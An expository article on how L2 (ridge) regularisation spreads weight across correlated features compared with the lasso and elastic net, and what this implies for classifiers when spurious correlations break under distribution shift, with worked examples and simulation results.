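# Why L2 regularisation spreads weight across correlated features, and what this means for how classifiers generalise

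## Linear classifiers, penalties on weights, and features that stop working

L2 regularisation, which statisticians call ridge regression, keeps a predictive model's weights small when fitting it. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proposed it in 1970 for regressions whose inputs overlap so heavily that ordinary least squares gives unstable estimates, and it is now routinely used with genetic data, text and neural networks. When several inputs carry similar information, ridge regression gives some weight to each of them instead of picking one. This often improves prediction, but it can also leave a classifier dependent on inputs that tracked the right answer in the training data and later stop doing so.

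### Scores, losses and scales

A linear classifier gives each example a score. It multiplies every input, or feature, by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b, the intercept:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

The features might be word counts in a film review or the activity of genes in a blood sample. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier predicts +1 when the score f(x) is positive and −1 when it is negative, and the points with a score of zero form the decision boundary. The signed score m = y·f(x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

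Fitting the model means finding weights that make some loss small over the training examples. Squared loss, (y − f(x))², is the usual choice in regression, where y is a quantity. It also works for classes, but for labels of ±1 it equals (1 − m)², where m is the signed score, so a correct score of 3 gives the same loss as a wrong score of −1. Logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), keeps falling as m rises, from 0.69 at m = 0 to 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5, but never reaches zero. A classifier that gets every training example right can therefore always lower its logistic loss by scaling up its weights.

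Two features correlate when they rise and fall together. Standardising a feature means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is the average product of the two standardised features, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

Standardising also matters for penalties, because otherwise a feature's unit affects how strongly it is penalised. A length in millimetres needs a weight a thousand times smaller than the same length in metres, so its squared weight is a million times smaller. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) gives this dependence on units as the reason for scaling every variable to variance 1 before fitting. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that this scaling does not remove the correlations between features.

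### The two penalties

An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. An L1 penalty, which defines a method called the lasso, adds the sum of their absolute values:

L2 (ridge): training loss + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ²)

L1 (lasso): training loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

Neither sum normally includes the intercept. The number λ, zero or larger, controls how much keeping the weights small matters relative to fitting the training data. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and as λ grows without limit the weights go to zero.

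*Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) explains the benefit of accepting a worse fit to the training data in terms of bias and variance. A larger λ biases the weights towards zero but makes them depend less on which examples are in the training set. In a simulated regression with 100 observations and 54 features, the least-squares weights are right on average but far off in any one sample, while ridge weights at a well-chosen λ lie much closer to the true ones and predict better. The best λ isn't known in advance, so practitioners usually pick it by cross-validation. They fit the model on part of the data, measure the error on the rest, repeat with different parts, and keep the λ with the lowest error.

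The slope of the L2 penalty, w², shrinks to zero as w approaches zero, whereas the slope of the L1 penalty, |w|, stays the same size. If the features are uncorrelated, each is scaled to have a sum of squares of 1, and least squares gives two of them weights of 3 and 0.4, then ridge (L2) with λ = 1 halves both weights, to 1.5 and 0.2. With the same λ, the lasso (L1) subtracts 0.5 from the larger weight, leaving 2.5, and sets the smaller to exactly zero. The L2 penalty is also lower for two weights of ½ than for a single weight of 1, while the L1 penalty is the same for both. This difference is why ridge tends to spread weight over correlated features.

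Each penalty corresponds to a prior belief about the weights. Suppose the weights come from a Gaussian centred on zero with variance τ², and the observations carry Gaussian noise with variance σ². A Gaussian's log density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so the most probable weights, given the data, are the ridge weights with λ = σ²/τ². A stronger belief that the weights are small means a larger λ. With a Laplace prior, whose log density falls with the absolute distance, the most probable weights are those of the lasso. The Laplace prior has more of its mass near zero and longer tails, so it suits problems where most features have no effect and a few have large effects, while the Gaussian suits problems where many features each contribute a little. Neither prior contains information about whether a feature's contribution will last.

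### Cows on grass, camels on sand

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a classifier trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the classifier reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies cows photographed on a sandy beach. The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds in training and afterwards. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but may later stop doing so, or reverse. The change from the training photographs to the later ones is a distribution shift, and data from after the change are out-of-distribution.

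The cow-and-camel classifier is a thought experiment, though later papers often attribute it to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Beery and colleagues trained no such classifier, but they found the same problem in real photographs. A commercial image tagger recognised a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence and missed cows on a beach. They also trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% at camera locations that appeared in the training data and 41% at new locations in the same region with the same kinds of animal.

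Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on data outside the training set. Cross-validation cannot determine this, because the held-out photographs come from the same pastures and deserts as the training photographs.

A spurious feature can also attract weight without a penalty. In a small example from the same paper, a cause X₁ produces an outcome Y with noise of variance σ², and Y produces a measurement X₂ with noise of variance 1. At σ² = 10, unpenalised least squares predicts Y best with a weight of 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂. If the process that produces X₂ later changes, the predictions will suffer because they depend mostly on X₂.

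A classifier can have high average accuracy even if it depends on a spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph. If a set of 1,000 photographs has 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, a classifier that uses only the background scores 90% overall and 0% on each of the two small groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is one combination of label and spurious feature. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use "majority groups" for those in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and "minority groups" for the rest.

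The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be large in practice. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, with most birds on the matching background. A standard image network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

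### The max-margin classifier

Training data are linearly separable when some linear classifier gets every example right. Usually many do, and they can disagree about new examples. The max-margin classifier is the one of these whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training example, and that distance is its margin.

A little geometry ties the margin to the L2 penalty. Leave out the intercept, and write ‖w‖ for the L2 norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. An example with signed score m lies at a distance m/‖w‖ from the boundary. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number moves neither the boundary nor the example, so one may rescale until the smallest signed score in the training set is exactly 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin belongs to the smallest weights:

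minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ², subject to m ≥ 1 for every training example

The quantity to minimise is the L2 penalty itself.

In the cow and camel example, shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, each example requires the two weights to sum to at least 1. The weights that meet this condition with the smallest sum of squares are ½ on shape and ½ on background. A cow on sand then scores zero. If the background is a stronger signal, ±2 instead of ±1, the weights become 0.2 on shape and 0.4 on background. A cow on sand then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the classifier labels it a camel. But adding a single cow on sand to the training set changes the weights to 1 on shape and 0 on background.

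So one exception is enough to fix the problem in this toy version, but real features are messier. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, ran a comparable test on handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class, 5 to 9 as the other, and an extra feature standing in for background colour. Although the digits alone were enough to separate the classes, strengthening the link between colour and class in training made the max-margin classifier steadily worse on test data where that link was reversed.

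Two theorems make the max-margin classifier relevant even to people who don't set out to fit one. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2003) proves the first, which is that L2-penalised logistic regression on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier as the penalty strength λ goes to zero. The weights converge in direction, w/‖w‖, which alone determines the predicted class. Their size grows without limit as λ falls, because larger scores keep lowering the logistic loss. When an example's signed score m is large, its loss is very close to exp(−m), so the example with the smallest signed score dominates the total.

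If two directions have margins of 0.2 and 0.1 and both sets of weights are scaled up to a norm of 100, the example nearest the boundary has a loss of about exp(−20) with the wider margin and exp(−10) with the narrower one, a ratio of roughly 22,000. The wider margin therefore gives a lower total loss on any training set with fewer examples than that, and scaling the weights further extends this to larger sets. With an L1 penalty, the same argument leads to the classifier with the largest margin relative to its L1 norm. The argument assumes separable data, which Rosset and colleagues call a mild assumption when the features are very numerous.

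The other theorem involves no penalty. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On separable data with logistic loss, the weights grow forever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges to that of the max-margin classifier from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. Each example contributes to a step roughly in proportion to exp(−m), so late in training only the examples nearest the boundary still count. The weights approach a combination of those examples alone, as in the max-margin solution.

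The direction of the weights converges very slowly. After t steps, the loss shrinks like 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the final one typically shrinks only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap, so a classifier whose training stops early may still be some distance from the final direction. Similarly, for squared loss with more features than examples, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the solution with the smallest L2 norm.

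Both results have limits. Soudry and colleagues note that the penalised solution is generally not a max-margin classifier at a fixed λ above zero. According to Ji and Telgarsky (2018), when the classes overlap, gradient descent follows the max-margin direction for a separable part of the data, with a finite offset that fits the rest.

The outcome also depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues warned that it changes with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each weight. Later work, as summarised in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), found that Adam still reaches the L2 max-margin direction if its formula keeps a fixed positive stability constant, the small number that prevents division by zero. Without the constant, Adam maximises a margin based on a different norm.

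An L2 preference can therefore shape a classifier even when nobody added a penalty. Whether sharing weight among correlated features helps or hurts on new data depends on the features. The average of ten noisy readings of an animal's shape is better than any single reading, even when the animal is on a beach. If half of the readings are of the grass instead, the average may look just as good on the training photographs but fail on the beach.

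## Two near-copies of one measurement

If a data set contains the same measurement k times over, the training examples determine only the total weight on the copies. A model with weights w₁, …, wₖ on them makes exactly the same predictions as any other model whose weights add up to the same total, c. The penalty alone settles how to divide that total. For the L2 penalty, the sum of squares breaks into a fixed part and a part that depends on the division:

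w₁² + … + wₖ² = c²/k + (w₁ − c/k)² + … + (wₖ − c/k)²

Everything after c²/k is zero when each copy has a weight of c/k, and positive otherwise. The L2 penalty is therefore smallest, at c²/k, when the copies share the weight equally. Splitting a given total equally across ten copies gives a tenth of the penalty of putting it all on one. The L1 penalty is |c| for every division in which the weights share a sign, so it doesn't favour any of these divisions.

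Splitting a weight across copies of an input reduces its penalty, so ridge regression gives the copies more total weight than it would give a single input. Suppose an input and the outcome each have mean 0 and a sum of squares of 1 over the training examples, so the sum of their products is their correlation, and suppose this correlation is 0.6. Ridge with λ = 0.5 gives a lone input a weight of 0.6/(1 + 0.5) = 0.40. Two copies get 0.24 each, or 0.48 together, and ten copies get 0.57 together. In general, k copies receive the total weight that one copy would receive at a penalty of λ/k. (Hastie remarks that the copies' weights sum to the weight of a single copy, which is close to true only when λ is small.) Ridge therefore gives more total weight to a feature that the data set records many times, whether the feature is core or spurious.

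Zou and Hastie (2005) proved a more general result in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. The elastic net, their own method, adds both an L1 and an L2 penalty to the loss. Their Lemma 2 shows that identical inputs get identical weights at every λ above zero if the penalty is strictly convex, meaning that its value midway between two different sets of weights is always lower than the average of its values at the two.

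Suppose the best fit gave two identical inputs weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Replacing both weights with their average, 0.3, changes neither the predictions nor the training loss, but it lowers the penalty, so the original fit can't have been the best one. The proof assumes that swapping the two weights leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty w₁² + 4w₂² is also strictly convex, but swapping the weights changes it, and it divides the weight on identical inputs 4 to 1.

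The L1 penalty is not strictly convex, and the same lemma shows that any same-sign division of the lasso's total weight is equally good. Breheny's course notes, *Stability and the elastic net*, give an example with two observations and two identical inputs, where the lasso has infinitely many solutions. Coordinate descent, a common algorithm that updates one weight at a time, returns a different solution depending on the order of the inputs. Adding any amount of L2 penalty leaves a single solution, with equal weights.

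### When the copies are not exact

In this example, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, and only x₁ drives the outcome, with a true weight of 0.6. Both inputs and the outcome are scaled as before. The correlation between x₁ and the outcome is 0.60. The correlation between x₂ and the outcome is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, only because x₂ tracks x₁. We assume for now that the sample is large enough to ignore chance variation.

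Least squares recovers the true weights, 0.60 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. The lasso with a penalty of λ₁ = 0.2 gives 0.50 and 0. It reduces the weight on x₁ by half of λ₁, and it keeps the weight on x₂ at 0 because the sum of the products of x₂ with the remaining errors is 0.095, below the threshold of 0.1. Ridge with λ = 0.5 gives about 0.27 and 0.21, so x₂, which has no effect of its own, gets nearly as much weight as x₁, the cause.

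The reason is visible in the condition that ridge weights satisfy. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the slope with respect to each weight is zero, which works out as

λwᵢ = the sum of the products of xᵢ with the model's errors

Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with either input. Ridge leaves errors that are still related to both, and in the example the remaining relationship is 0.133 for x₁ and 0.106 for x₂. Dividing these values by 0.5 gives the ridge weights. Two inputs that track each other closely are related to any set of errors by about the same amount, so their weights must be close.

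Zou and Hastie's Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. For ridge regression it reads

|wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ |y| √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ

where |y| is the length of the outcome vector, the square root of its sum of squares. By the condition above, the gap between the weights is 1/λ times the sum of the products of xᵢ − xⱼ with the errors. That sum is at most the length of xᵢ − xⱼ, which is √(2(1 − ρ)), times the length of the error vector. The errors in turn can't be longer than y, because setting every weight to zero would already do that well at no penalty.

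The published statement measures y by the sum of its absolute values, but its proof gives a stronger result. Lorbert, Eis and colleagues (2010), in *Exploiting Covariate Similarity in Sparse Regression via the Pairwise Elastic Net*, restate it with the ordinary length of y. Zou and Hastie also require the two weights to have the same sign, but only the L1 part of the elastic net needs that. *Robust and Efficient Subspace Segmentation via Least Squares Regression* (2014) states the grouping effect for the L2 penalty alone and uses it to cluster data points. Its method fits each point as a combination of the others and relies on similar points getting similar weights.

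The bound is a poor estimate of the gap. In the example, the bound is 0.63, while the actual gap is 0.05. Even the least-squares weights, which differ by 0.60, would satisfy it. The bound is useful because, for any fixed λ, it shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1, so the gap must too. At ρ = 0.999, the bound is 0.09.

### What ridge keeps and what it discards

A change of coordinates gives the ridge weights exactly. We can replace x₁ and x₂ with a shared direction, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and a difference direction, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which are uncorrelated. Their sums of squares are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, 1 + ρ = 1.95 and 1 − ρ = 0.05, so nearly all the variation in the inputs is along the shared direction.

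With uncorrelated directions, ridge shrinks each one separately. If e is the eigenvalue of a direction, then

fraction of the least-squares weight that ridge keeps = e / (e + λ)

At λ = 0.5, ridge keeps 80% (1.95/2.45) of the least-squares component along the shared direction and 9% (0.05/0.55) of the component along the difference direction. The least-squares weights are 0.60 and 0, so their sum and difference are both 0.60. Ridge reduces the sum to 0.478 and the difference to 0.055, which gives weights of 0.27 and 0.21.

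The formula holds for any number of inputs, with the principal components of the data as the directions. For ten inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.95, the shared direction has an eigenvalue of 9.55 and keeps 95% of its weight, while the nine directions that distinguish the inputs still keep 9%. So when ridge spreads weight over inputs, it also concentrates weight on what they have in common. In the two-input example, all the information that identifies x₁ as the cause lies in the difference direction.

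### The problem that ridge regression was meant to solve

In a sample of ordinary size, the difference direction is mostly noise. Suppose chance moves the two correlations with the outcome from 0.60 and 0.57 to 0.62 and 0.55. The least-squares weights then jump from 0.60 and 0 to 1.00 and −0.40, while the ridge weights move only from 0.27 and 0.21 to 0.30 and 0.18.

Hoerl and Kennard (1970) wrote *Ridge Regression* to deal with jumps like that one. They worked at the University of Delaware and the chemical company Du Pont, and they had in mind equations fitted to industrial processes. Least squares kept giving these equations weights that were far too large, some with the wrong sign, which made no sense as physics or chemistry. An engineer could treat the equation as a black box or drop inputs until the correlations went away, but Hoerl and Kennard found both unsatisfactory for anyone who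 wanted to use the equation to control the process.

They showed how much correlation increases the error in the least-squares weights. The expected squared distance between these weights and the true ones is the noise variance times the sum of 1/e over all directions. For two uncorrelated inputs, that sum is 2. At ρ = 0.95, it is 1/1.95 + 1/0.05 = 20.5, and nearly all of it comes from the difference direction.

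Their main theorem is that some λ above zero always reduces this expected squared distance. As λ rises from zero, the variance of the weights falls immediately, while the squared bias starts out flat, so a small enough penalty must help. The theorem doesn't give the best λ, because that depends on the true weights. Hoerl and Kennard suggested plotting each weight against λ, which they called the ridge trace, and choosing a value at which the weights had stabilised, their signs looked right and the fit had not become much worse.

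### Breaking the correlation

Suppose now that x₂ comes loose from x₁ after training. Each input keeps its variance, x₁ still drives the outcome with a weight of 0.6, but x₂ no longer carries any information about it. The excess error of a model is the average squared difference between its predictions and the best possible ones, 0.6x₁, in units of the outcome's variance. If r is the correlation between the inputs in the new data, the excess error is

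(w₁ − 0.6)² + w₂² + 2r(w₁ − 0.6)w₂

For ridge with λ = 0.5, the first two terms are 0.112 and 0.045. When r is 0.95, the third term is −0.134 and cancels most of their sum, because the weight on x₂ makes up for the weight missing from x₁. The excess error is then 0.022. When r falls to zero, the third term does too, and the excess error rises to 0.156. If r were −0.95, it would be 0.290. The lasso put no weight on x₂, so its excess error is 0.010 in all three cases.

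Most of ridge's loss at r = 0 comes from too little weight on x₁ rather than from the useless weight on x₂, so deleting x₂ from the fitted model would remove only 0.045 of the 0.156. Raising the weight on x₁ requires refitting the model without x₂.

| Fit | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Excess error at r = 0.95 | Excess error at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ₁ = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
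| Ridge, λ = 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.010 | 0.123 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.022 | 0.156 |
| Ridge, λ = 5 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.190 | 0.270 |
| No weight on either | 0 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

The contrast with the lasso remains when λ is chosen fairly. At λ = 0.23, ridge matches the lasso's excess error while the correlation holds, but its excess error is twelve times the lasso's once the correlation breaks. Even λ = 0.05, which adds almost no error under training conditions, moves a quarter of the total weight to x₂.

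The overall shrinkage of the weights does not harm a classifier, but splitting the weight between the two features still does. If the inputs are Gaussian, the ridge score at λ = 0.5 has the same sign as x₁ for about 96% of examples before the break and 79% after it.

The table makes least squares and the lasso look too good because it assumes unlimited data. With 50 observations, x₂ will have the higher sample correlation with the outcome about one time in five. Suppose the two correlations swap, giving 0.57 for x₁ and 0.60 for x₂. The lasso then puts its whole weight of 0.50 on x₂. Its excess error is 0.04 while the inputs stay together and 0.61 after they separate, which is much worse than using neither input. Ridge puts a weight of 0.21 on x₁ and 0.27 on x₂. The swap raises its excess error after separation only from 0.16 to 0.22, while the lasso's rises from 0.01 to 0.61.

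Least squares also does badly in small samples. When the new inputs are uncorrelated, the excess error is the squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones, which is the quantity in Hoerl and Kennard's theorem. Averaged over samples of 50 observations, it is 0.26 for least squares and 0.16 for ridge with λ = 0.5. So ridge can have the lower error even after a spurious input has failed, because the least-squares weights vary so much from sample to sample. This advantage disappears at about 80 observations, because larger samples reduce the noise in the least-squares weights but not ridge's bias at this λ.

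### Two readings of one quantity

The same correlation of 0.95 could also arise if x₁ and x₂ were two thermometers in one tank, each with its own small measurement noise. Suppose the outcome depends on the true temperature with a weight of 0.6. Each thermometer then correlates with the outcome at 0.585. Least squares gives each a weight of 0.30, and ridge with λ = 0.5 gives each 0.24. Equal weights are correct here because the two readings are equally informative about the temperature.

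Averaging two readings with independent noise halves the noise variance. For near-copies the gain is slight because there is little noise to remove. In this example, the total squared error falls from 0.658 with one thermometer to 0.649 with the best use of both. Averaging helps more when the readings are noisier. If they correlated at only 0.5, one reading would explain 18% of the variance in the outcome and their average would explain 24%.

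The larger benefit comes when a thermometer breaks. Suppose one starts to give readings with the usual spread but no relation to the temperature. The ridge model's total squared error rises from 0.66 to 0.83, whichever thermometer breaks. A least-squares model that uses only one thermometer also starts at 0.66. Its error stays there if the unused thermometer breaks, but rises to 1.34 if the one it uses breaks, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the average outcome.

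With unlimited data, least squares and the lasso would also share the weight equally here, but in practice they don't do so reliably. Across samples of 50 observations, the gap between the two least-squares weights has a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 0.07 for ridge. The lasso at λ₁ = 0.2 gives one thermometer zero weight in roughly half of these samples.

It is easier to see why ridge regression suits the thermometers when it is described as training on noisy inputs. Hastie shows that fitting least squares to many copies of the training data, each with fresh independent noise added to every input, gives approximately the ridge weights. *Federated Learning* (2025) presents the same equivalence as data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. In the units used here, λ = 0.5 corresponds to noise with half the variance of each input. Randomly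 deleting inputs has the same effect. For standardised inputs, λ = 0.5 matches blanking out each input independently a third of the time and scaling up the rest to compensate.

Ridge weights are therefore best when every input is equally likely to fail and the failures are unrelated. Two thermometers of the same make come close to meeting these conditions. In the earlier example, only x₂ could fail, and a penalty that treats both inputs alike can't account for that difference.

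We also can't expect to distinguish the two situations using the training data. The correlations with the outcome differ by 0.03 in one and are equal in the other, but with 50 observations the difference has a standard error of about 0.036. Breheny gives a genetic example in which two neighbouring gene variants may nearly always be inherited together, although one is harmless and the other highly damaging. Breheny considers dividing the weight between them a reasonable compromise because it is often so hard to establish which one is responsible. That is sensible advice for patients in whom the variants still occur together, but in a population where they don't, the model would raise a false alarm for patients who carry only the harmless one.

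### Units and very strong penalties

All of these results depend on both inputs having the same scale. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that ridge weights change with the units of the inputs. Least-squares predictions stay the same. If a change of units makes the values of x₂ ten times larger, the penalty for the same effect on the prediction becomes a hundred times smaller. The proof of Lemma 2 failed because of the same kind of unequal penalty.

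Ridge with λ = 0.5 then gives x₁ a weight of 0.10 and x₂ a weight equivalent to 0.47 in the old units. In training conditions the excess error rises only from 0.022 to 0.024. After the break it is 0.470 instead of 0.156, which is worse than using neither input. If x₁ had been the input with the larger numbers, the weights would have been 0.59 and 0.005, and the break would have done almost no harm. The choice of units can therefore determine whether the model still works after the shift, even though it hardly affects the cross-validation score. Standardising the inputs removes this dependence on units, but it assumes that one standard deviation of every input is equally meaningful for the problem.

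As the penalty grows, the overlap between inputs has less effect on ridge's weights. Zou and Hastie call this decorrelation. Ridge gives the same weights as a least-squares calculation that first divides every correlation between inputs by 1 + λ, and then divides all the resulting weights by 1 + λ. At λ = 0.5, the correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.63. When λ is very large, the correlations shrink almost to zero, and each weight is nearly proportional to that input's own covariance with the outcome. The condition on the errors gives the same result, since a model with tiny weights has errors almost equal to y. In the two-input example, the weight on x₂ as a share of that on x₁ rises from 0 under least squares to 79% at λ = 0.5, and approaches 95%, the ratio of 0.57 to 0.60, as λ grows further.

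When ridge ignores the overlap between copies of an input, it treats each copy as additional evidence. Suppose one input has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and a second input, uncorrelated with the first, has a correlation of 0.3 and appears as ten exact copies. Least squares would give the first input twice the total weight of the copies. Ridge gives them equal total weight at λ = 1.25, and under a very strong penalty it gives the copies five times the weight of the first input, which is the better predictor.

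## Gene data and simulations: when sharing weight predicts better than selecting

A gene-expression study typically measures thousands of genes in fewer than a hundred patients. Genes in the same biological pathway tend to rise and fall together, so the data contain many near-copies. Most of the genes have nothing to do with the disease. Ridge shares weight among the near-copies but also gives some to every irrelevant gene. The lasso drops most irrelevant genes, but it also keeps only some of the near-copies, chosen more or less arbitrarily. Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net for data of this kind and compared it with ridge and the lasso on simulated regressions whose true weights they knew. The training and test data came from the same source, so the features were correlated in the same way in both.

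### Four simulated regressions

The first three designs come from Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* (1996), which introduced the lasso. For each design, Zou and Hastie generated 50 data sets, fitted the models on a training part and chose the penalty strengths on a separate validation part. The table gives the median squared error on test data, excluding the outcome's own noise, which has a variance of 9 in the first two designs and 225 in the other two.

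| Design | Training observations | True weights | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Few true inputs | 20 | 3, 1.5 and 2; five zeros | 4.49 | 3.06 | 2.51 |
| 2. All inputs matter equally | 20 | eight of 0.85 | 2.84 | 3.87 | 3.16 |
| 3. Many correlated inputs | 100 | twenty of 2; twenty zeros | 39.5 | 65.0 | 56.6 |
| 4. Three tight groups plus noise | 50 | fifteen of 3; 25 zeros | 64.5 | 46.6 | 34.5 |

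The gap between ridge and the lasso is two to three standard errors in designs 1, 2 and 4, and more than seven in design 3.

In design 1, ridge applies the same λ to all eight inputs. A λ large enough to suppress the weights on the five useless inputs also considerably shrinks the weight whose true value is 3, while a smaller λ leaves chance weights on those inputs. The lasso takes a similar amount off every weight, so it can remove the small ones while shrinking the large one less than ridge does. It still kept five inputs in the median data set, two more than it needed.

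Tibshirani also tried a more extreme version in which only one of the eight inputs mattered. The lasso had an error of 0.89, least squares 2.89 and ridge 3.53. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some λ improves on the least-squares weights, but cross-validation on 20 observations evidently did not find a good one.

Design 2 reverses the result because all the true weights are small and equal, which is close to what the Gaussian prior behind ridge assumes. The lasso kept six of the eight inputs in the median data set, so it typically dropped two that mattered. In Tibshirani's own run of this design, ridge had a larger advantage, with an error of 2.30 against about 5 for the lasso.

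In design 3, half of the forty inputs have no effect on the outcome, but every pair correlates at 0.5. The direction that all forty share therefore has an eigenvalue of 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, and each of the other 39 directions has an eigenvalue of 0.5. About 98% of the variance that the inputs can explain lies along the shared direction, so a model with a weight of 1 on every input would miss only the other 2%. Ridge comes close to that model. The lasso, which ought to benefit from having useless inputs to drop, kept a median of 24 inputs. It used much of the information in 100 noisy observations to choose them, though the choice hardly affects the predictions. The twenty useless inputs, like x₂ in the two-input example, predict the outcome only because they correlate with inputs that drive it.

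### Why ridge loses the fourth design

The fifteen useful inputs in design 4 form three groups of five. The members of each group are slightly noisy copies of one hidden variable, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.99. Ridge handles these groups well because it gives the members nearly equal weights, and their true weights are equal. Its error comes largely from the other 25 inputs, which are independent of each other and of the outcome.

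The difficulty follows from the formula e/(e + λ) in the two-input example, which gives the fraction of the least-squares weight that ridge keeps along a direction with eigenvalue e. The shared direction of each group has an eigenvalue of about 5, and each noise input is a separate direction with an eigenvalue of 1. At λ = 1, ridge keeps five-sixths of the weight along the groups' shared directions, where it should keep nearly all, and half of the chance weight on each noise input, where it should keep none. If we ignore chance correlations between inputs, ridge's lowest possible error is about 56, at a λ near 1. This is not far from the 64.5 in the simulation. At λ = 1, half of the calculated error comes from the noise inputs, a third from shrinking the groups' weights, and the rest from chance error in those weights. A larger λ reduces the error from the noise inputs but shrinks the groups'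 weights more. Without the 25 noise inputs, the same calculation gives an error of about 14.

The lasso can set the noise weights to zero, and it loses little by putting most of a group's weight on a few members. A group's true weights add up to 15, and putting all 15 on one member adds only 1.8 to the error because that member is so close to the other four. Ridge lost in design 4 because it also gave weight to the noise inputs, so the result is not evidence against sharing weight among near-copies.

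### Adding the two penalties together

The elastic net minimises the training loss plus both penalties:

training loss + λ₁(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|) + λ₂(w₁² + … + wₚ²)

The L1 part removes inputs, and the L2 part keeps the weights of correlated inputs close together, by Zou and Hastie's grouping theorem. Minimising this sum directly gives what they call the naive elastic net, which shrinks the weights twice. With uncorrelated inputs, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and a least-squares weight of 3, the L1 part subtracts 0.5 and the L2 part then halves the result, leaving 1.25. Zou and Hastie undo the second shrinkage by multiplying every weight by 1 + λ₂, which gives 2.5, the same as the lasso. The L2 part's remaining effect is the decorrelation described earlier, so the final elastic net is a lasso that treats every correlation between inputs as if it were smaller by a factor of 1 + λ₂.

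In design 4, the elastic net had the lowest error of any method, 34.5, and kept a median of 16 inputs when 15 were useful, while the lasso kept 11. The elastic net also beat the lasso in the other three designs, by 13% to 18%. It did not beat ridge in designs 2 and 3, where ridge did well. In those designs the naive version, which skips the rescaling, had errors of 2.73 and 41.0, close to ridge, while the rescaled version had 3.16 and 56.6. The shrinkage that the rescaling removes was evidently useful where every input carries some signal.

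The elastic net removes only inputs that are unrelated to the outcome. In the two-input example, with λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5, it gives x₁ a weight of 0.34 and x₂, which has no effect of its own, a weight of 0.26. The lasso gave them 0.50 and 0. An input that is correlated with a useful one stays in the model, which carries the same risk as under ridge if the two later stop being correlated.

### Tests on patients

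Zou and Hastie tested gene selection on real data from 72 leukaemia patients, with the activity of 7,129 genes measured for each. The task was to distinguish acute lymphoblastic from acute myeloid leukaemia. They trained on 38 patients, 27 with the lymphoblastic type and 11 with the myeloid, and tested on the other 34. Before each fit, they kept only the 1,000 genes whose activity differed most clearly between the two types. They repeated this screening inside every fold of the cross-validation, so the held-out patients could not influence it.

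The lasso can keep no more inputs than there are observations, so here it can keep at most 38 genes. The elastic net has no such limit, because its L2 part is equivalent to adding one artificial observation for each input. It kept 45 genes and classified all 34 test patients correctly. Two methods that repeatedly discarded the least useful genes, a support vector machine (a max-margin method) and a penalised logistic regression, made one error each. A method based on shrunken class averages made two errors, and the method from the original leukaemia study made four.

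These differences are too small to rank the methods. A classifier that misdiagnoses 5% of patients would get 34 out of 34 right about one time in six. In cross-validation on the training patients, the elastic net made three errors and three of the four other methods made two. The comparison included neither plain ridge nor the plain lasso, and cross-validation chose a λ₂ of only 0.01, at which the grouping effect is weak. The test shows that a model with 45 genes can classify patients accurately, but it provides little evidence about whether sharing weight among related genes was the reason.

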